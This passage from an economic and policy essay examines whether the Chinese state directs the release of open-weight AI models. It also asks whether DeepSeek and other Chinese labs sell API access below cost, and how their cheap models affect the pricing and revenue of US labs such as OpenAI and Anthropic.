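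The Chinese state does support AI companies. Luong reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. The government also subsidizes customers' access to models through APIs and pays for model licenses. State investors are common throughout China's technology industry, and *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how their money has reshaped start-up funding. This practice predates the AI boom. Singer and Sheehan noted that Chinese governments created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018.

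Luong did not say that any of this support depended on publishing weights. Cheap electricity helps a closed model as much as an open one. A subsidy for buying licenses probably helps closed models more, because most customers can use an open model's weights for free. If officials wanted to encourage open releases, they would do better to reserve the money for companies that publish their weights.

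Model developers may not be the main recipients of state support. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that this support concentrates on chips and programming frameworks, while models and applications get "much less direct state support". In September 2026, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* put China's total AI buildout at 15–20% of US investment, even though it projected that Chinese capital spending would double that year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion).

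China's national AI fund put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised roughly 50 billion. That is 2% of the money raised, and it bought an even smaller share of the company, since the investors together acquired only part of it. Liang has said that the government would not give him a cent. Both can be true if he meant grants, because a fund that buys shares expects a return. DeepSeek also has other sources of money. In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the company was raising at least $12 billion more, with backing from the internet company Tencent.

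The size of the stake is a poor measure of the government's power, though. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, as Singer and Sheehan recount, Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state entities took board seats at some companies. If officials told Liang to stop publishing weights, he would presumably stop, whoever owned his shares. But their ability to stop him doesn't show that they asked him to publish the weights.

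The House chairmen also claimed that state money helps leading developers sustain heavy losses. That could be true even if the companies decide for themselves whether to release their model weights.

### Direction or endorsement?

Some of China's biggest companies do not release all their models openly, which suggests that the government does not require it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes selected models and tools but concentrates on its own products. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reported that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Alibaba had already kept some of its best models closed, and it worried developers again in the spring of 2026 by shifting away from open releases. Taipei Times (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than half of the world's open-model downloads. If the government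 were using open models to make foreigners dependent on China, it would have had good reason to prevent Alibaba's shift.

Specialists disagree about how large a role the government plays. Luong gave the state the largest role, under the heading "State-Directed Open AI", and wrote that China had gone "all in" on open source. But Luong called it an open question whether this was "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". In Luong's account, Beijing gains even if no American lab fails, because cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, warehouses and robots. These produce data that competitors can't easily obtain, which companies use to improve their systems.

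Meinhardt and colleagues gave the companies more of the credit. They judged that government support had played a "substantial role" but was not the sole determinant of success, and they warned that the support might not last. They also described a cause that doesn't depend on the government. Once some developers had succeeded with permissive licenses, their competitors came under pressure to release models too, and they cite Baidu's reversal in 2025 as an example. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise credits both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus.

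In Singer and Sheehan's account, R1 surprised China's leaders, so they can hardly have planned its effect. This best fits the view that the government endorsed the releases later rather than directing them. The government had set broad goals since 2017 and supported the industry throughout, which could be used to defend Luong's heading. But by that standard closed Chinese models would be state-directed too, so it doesn't explain why a company chose to publish its weights.

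### Limits on openness

The government has more direct control over what companies may offer the public. Before launching a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to China Policy. The regulator can also penalize open-source sites that fail to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly.

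On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It also simplifies licensing for open-source exports and leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

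The exemption covers models that people can already download. A new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so a lab whose next model contained a listed technology might first need a license, even if only a simplified one. That would give officials a say over individual releases, which is closer to direction than anything in AI Plus, although they would be using it to decide what companies must hold back.

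The draft controls and the limits on foreign access that Beijing has reportedly considered both come too early to fit the theory that China wants to trap its customers. A supplier with that plan would wait until customers couldn't leave before restricting access. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, predicted roughly that sequence, with graduated restrictions starting around late 2028, after the Chinese market had consolidated, foreign users had become locked in and models had become commodities. The draft controls came two years earlier.

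Singer and Sheehan offered a different reason to expect restrictions. They argued that the Party loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong, so the success of open models could make officials less willing to permit them. The November article in the *People's Daily*, published five weeks after the draft appeared, showed little sign of such reluctance. It opened with Moonshot's release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the newspaper called the largest open-source model in the world.

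## Are the models sold below cost, and are US labs losing business to them?

A company with low enough costs can undercut its rivals without losing money or getting help from Beijing. The weights are free, so the relevant prices are what developers charge for API access. Those prices can cover the cost of inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests, without ever recovering the cost of development, which includes researchers, data, training and failed experiments.

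### The 2024 price war

Some Chinese companies probably have sold below inference cost, but the clearest case was a price war over customers in China. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Zhipu cut a price five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. In July, Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 that Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product. He said ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, and that this led the others to cut theirs. He thought the big companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek, so he hadn't expected any of them to match its price at a loss.

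Liang said DeepSeek's own price was slightly above cost. "Our principle is not to incur losses nor to make excessive profits," he said, in a translation from The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*. He was guessing at his competitors' costs, but if he was right, the companies losing money included ByteDance and Baidu. Their models were closed, so those losses weren't part of a plan to give weights away.

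### DeepSeek's margins

In February 2025 DeepSeek published usage figures for its V3 and R1 models on GitHub. In 24 hours the models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. About 56% of the input tokens came from a cache, which stores text the models have already processed so that DeepSeek can reuse it cheaply.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists R1's prices per million tokens as $0.14 for cached input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output. At those prices, cached input would have brought in about $48,000, new input $146,000 and output $368,000. DeepSeek put the total at $562,027 and the computing cost at $87,072, enough to rent about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips for a day at $2 an hour each. The difference is 545% of the cost, or about 85% of the revenue.

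DeepSeek said its real revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical $562,027, as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported. The calculation applies R1's price to every token, but V3 was cheaper, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and people used its website and app for free. ChinaTalk later treated the $562,027 as money the API had earned, which overstates DeepSeek's income. Still, less than a sixth of that sum would have paid for the computers.

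In the unconfirmed transcript from 虎嗅网, Liang described a similar margin to investors in May 2026. He said DeepSeek sets its API price so that newly bought equipment pays for itself in about ten months. Equipment that lasts five years would then earn back its price six times, which matches the sixfold profit he mentioned. Over three years, the other depreciation period he gave, it would earn back 3.6 times its price. He said DeepSeek still had room to cut prices, but also that doubling them would nearly double its revenue because customers would use almost as many tokens.

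Liang was trying to impress investors, but the 2025 figures point the same way.

### Paying for development

By Liang's numbers, DeepSeek wasn't yet covering its full costs. He told the investors that about $1 billion in annual revenue would cover research and all its other costs. In the translation from The Low Down, he spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year and said the company wouldn't be far from a net profit after that.

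The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, so it would have lost money even if running models for its customers had cost nothing. The loss therefore doesn't show that its API prices are below inference cost. MiniMax's overall results would be even harder to use as evidence about API prices, because the company also earns money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to its Hong Kong listing document.

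If selling below full development cost counts as dumping, most young AI companies are dumping. Anyone who accuses the Chinese companies of dumping is assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't earned back their investment either.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could make development cheaper because good training examples are expensive. Liang told his investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data and that the company couldn't afford as much high-quality annotation as US labs. A developer that uses distillation can skip some of this work. It may pay for the answers, but it doesn't pay for the research behind the stronger model. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

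Distillation doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to run a model of a given size, so it can't explain a low inference cost. It also weakens the charge of selling below cost, because a developer that spent less on building a model has less to recover from customers. American labs might reasonably consider that unfair, but their complaint would be about copying. It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies saved. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was one of several reasons their models had narrowed the gap.

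### What other hosts charge

Anyone can run DeepSeek's models, so outsiders can check its claims about inference cost. If an unrelated company sells the same model at the same price and makes a profit, DeepSeek could also be selling it without losing money.

In May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, starting another price war in China, as Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* shows that in June, DeepSeek charged $91 for a month's use of V4 Pro, its flagship model, with 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. Three American hosts, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together, charged $273, $365 and $447 for the same use. DeepSeek could have been selling below cost or running the model much more efficiently, as Liang claimed it was.

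The evidence is better for V4 Flash, a smaller model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens until mid-August. Later that month, competing hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, were charging between about $0.14 and $0.27, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page.

A commenter on Hacker News objected that such comparisons leave out cached input, which makes up most of the text in long coding sessions. DeepInfra charged less than DeepSeek for new input and output, but almost six times as much for cached input. At the prices in the comment, a coding agent that used 90 million cached tokens, 10 million new ones and 2 million tokens of output would cost $2.21 to run at DeepSeek and $2.60 at DeepInfra. That difference is too small to suggest that DeepSeek was selling far below cost.

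Price lists don't show whether the hosts make money. Some might accept losses to attract customers, but that is a poor strategy when customers can get the same model elsewhere. If the hosts do make money, Liang's claim that his prices left them no profit was wrong for V4 Flash.

Moonshot's prices are higher. The same commenter said Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and the cheapest host charges $14, some of which may go to Moonshot under its license terms for large hosts. Both prices are above the $10 that *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) gives for Claude Sonnet 5, though the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

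### The August price increase

On August 16, DeepSeek more than quadrupled its peak-hour prices. The company said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing exceeded supply. Liang had told investors in May that demand would limit business sales, but three months later DeepSeek was using higher prices to move customers to quieter hours.

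DeepSeek's customers could switch to another provider and keep using the same model, which weakens any claim that this was the second half of a predatory scheme. On December 4, the prices on OpenRouter were still lower than those DeepSeek had set in August, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026).

| Price per million output tokens | DeepSeek before August 16 | DeepSeek from August 16 (off-peak to peak) | OpenRouter, December 4 |
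|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 to $1.32 | $0.27 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 to $3.96 | $1.51 |

The OpenRouter price for V4 Pro is well above the $0.87 that DeepSeek used to charge, so that earlier price might have been below cost. If it was, DeepSeek would have trouble recovering the loss from V4 Pro now that others sell it for less. Liang conceded in May that hosts could undercut him if he charged many times more. He also told the investors that no model company would make windfall profits, because too many companies compete and they differ little. A company planning to recover its losses through a later monopoly would expect to make such profits.

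DeepSeek doesn't charge foreigners less than Chinese customers, either, so by the usual test it isn't dumping V4 Pro. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gave the model's peak price in China as 27 yuan per million output tokens, or about $4, and the dollar price is $3.96.

### Who uses the models

Estimates of how widely people use Chinese models depend heavily on what is counted. A 2025 study by researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads from the site and American models 15.8%. The Taipei Times reported that Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for more than half of open-model downloads, a figure so much higher that it must cover a different set of models or a different period.

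Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can serve a million customers from one download. A hobbyist may download a model and never run it, and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. Closed models can't be downloaded, so they don't appear in the counts.

In mid-July 2026, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu held the top five places in OpenRouter's rankings of weekly token use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. By late August, Liu found eight Chinese models in the monthly top ten. But American models still attracted more spending, and Chinese models had the largest share in only seven of nearly thirty categories of work.

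OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, so they are more likely than others to try a cheap one. The rankings omit ChatGPT subscriptions, purchases directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models that companies run on their own machines.

American labs' shares of tokens and spending don't measure how much revenue they lose. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. A company that buys 100 million output tokens a month from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million pays $2,500. If it moved 95% of them to V4 Flash at its July price of $0.28 per million, it would pay $26.60 for V4 Flash and $125 for Opus. Anthropic would still get 82% of the company's spending, but its revenue from that customer would fall by 95%, and the customer would save almost all of that money.

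SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* reports that use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold in the months after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the traffic fell. DeepSeek earned nothing from the use on other companies' servers. The House chairmen's examples of American adopters include Airbnb and DoorDash, which paid the Chinese developers nothing. American labs lost sales to these adopters only if the companies would otherwise have bought closed models. Some might have used an American open model or not automated the work at all.

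Liu describes a clearer case of lost business. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server for some tasks he used to do with Anthropic's Claude Code. He finds it as good for about 70% of his daily work. But a video creator in Chengdu who goes by Cheng Xiao considers Claude smarter at complex coding. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so he pays an intermediary for access. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, he switched to OpenAI's Codex.

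### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert expects open models to reduce closed labs' profit margins, but he worries more about who makes the open models. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. He used Hugging Face download counts to argue that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones that summer. Researchers and start-ups build on the best available open models, so he feared that the United States would lose influence over AI research if those models were all Chinese. He proposed funding American labs devoted to open models, with at least 10,000 advanced chips.

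American companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta, have released more open models since then. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut with an open-weight model that customers can adapt. But no American model was in OpenRouter's top five in July, so the gap that worried Lambert hadn't closed.

### US prices and revenue

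At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, three weeks after launching it. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) linked the cut to pressure from Chinese models such as Kimi K3. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

Chinese competition was probably a major reason for OpenAI's price cuts, because the deepest cut was on the model it sells for high-volume routine work, where buyers have the most cheap alternatives. Anthropic's best model at the time, Fable 5, still cost $50 per million output tokens in mid-August. But American companies were competing for the same routine work, and Google released three new models in its inexpensive Gemini Flash line that July. OpenAI may also have cut prices to put pressure on Chinese challengers,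 which is how Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) described the cuts.

Americans ask whether DeepSeek sells below cost, and OpenAI's 80% price cut on Luna raises the same question about OpenAI. Unless OpenAI cut the cost of running Luna within those three weeks, it either had been charging at least five times its inference cost or had begun to sell below it. To earn the same revenue from Luna as before, OpenAI would have to sell five times as many tokens.

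OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly when the price war began. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The companies reached $100 billion a year and a half after R1, so cheap Chinese models had not stopped them from growing. They might have grown faster without the competition, though, and Todd's figure is too early to reflect the July price cuts. Whether they are earning back their investment also depends on how much they spend on chips, research and data centers.
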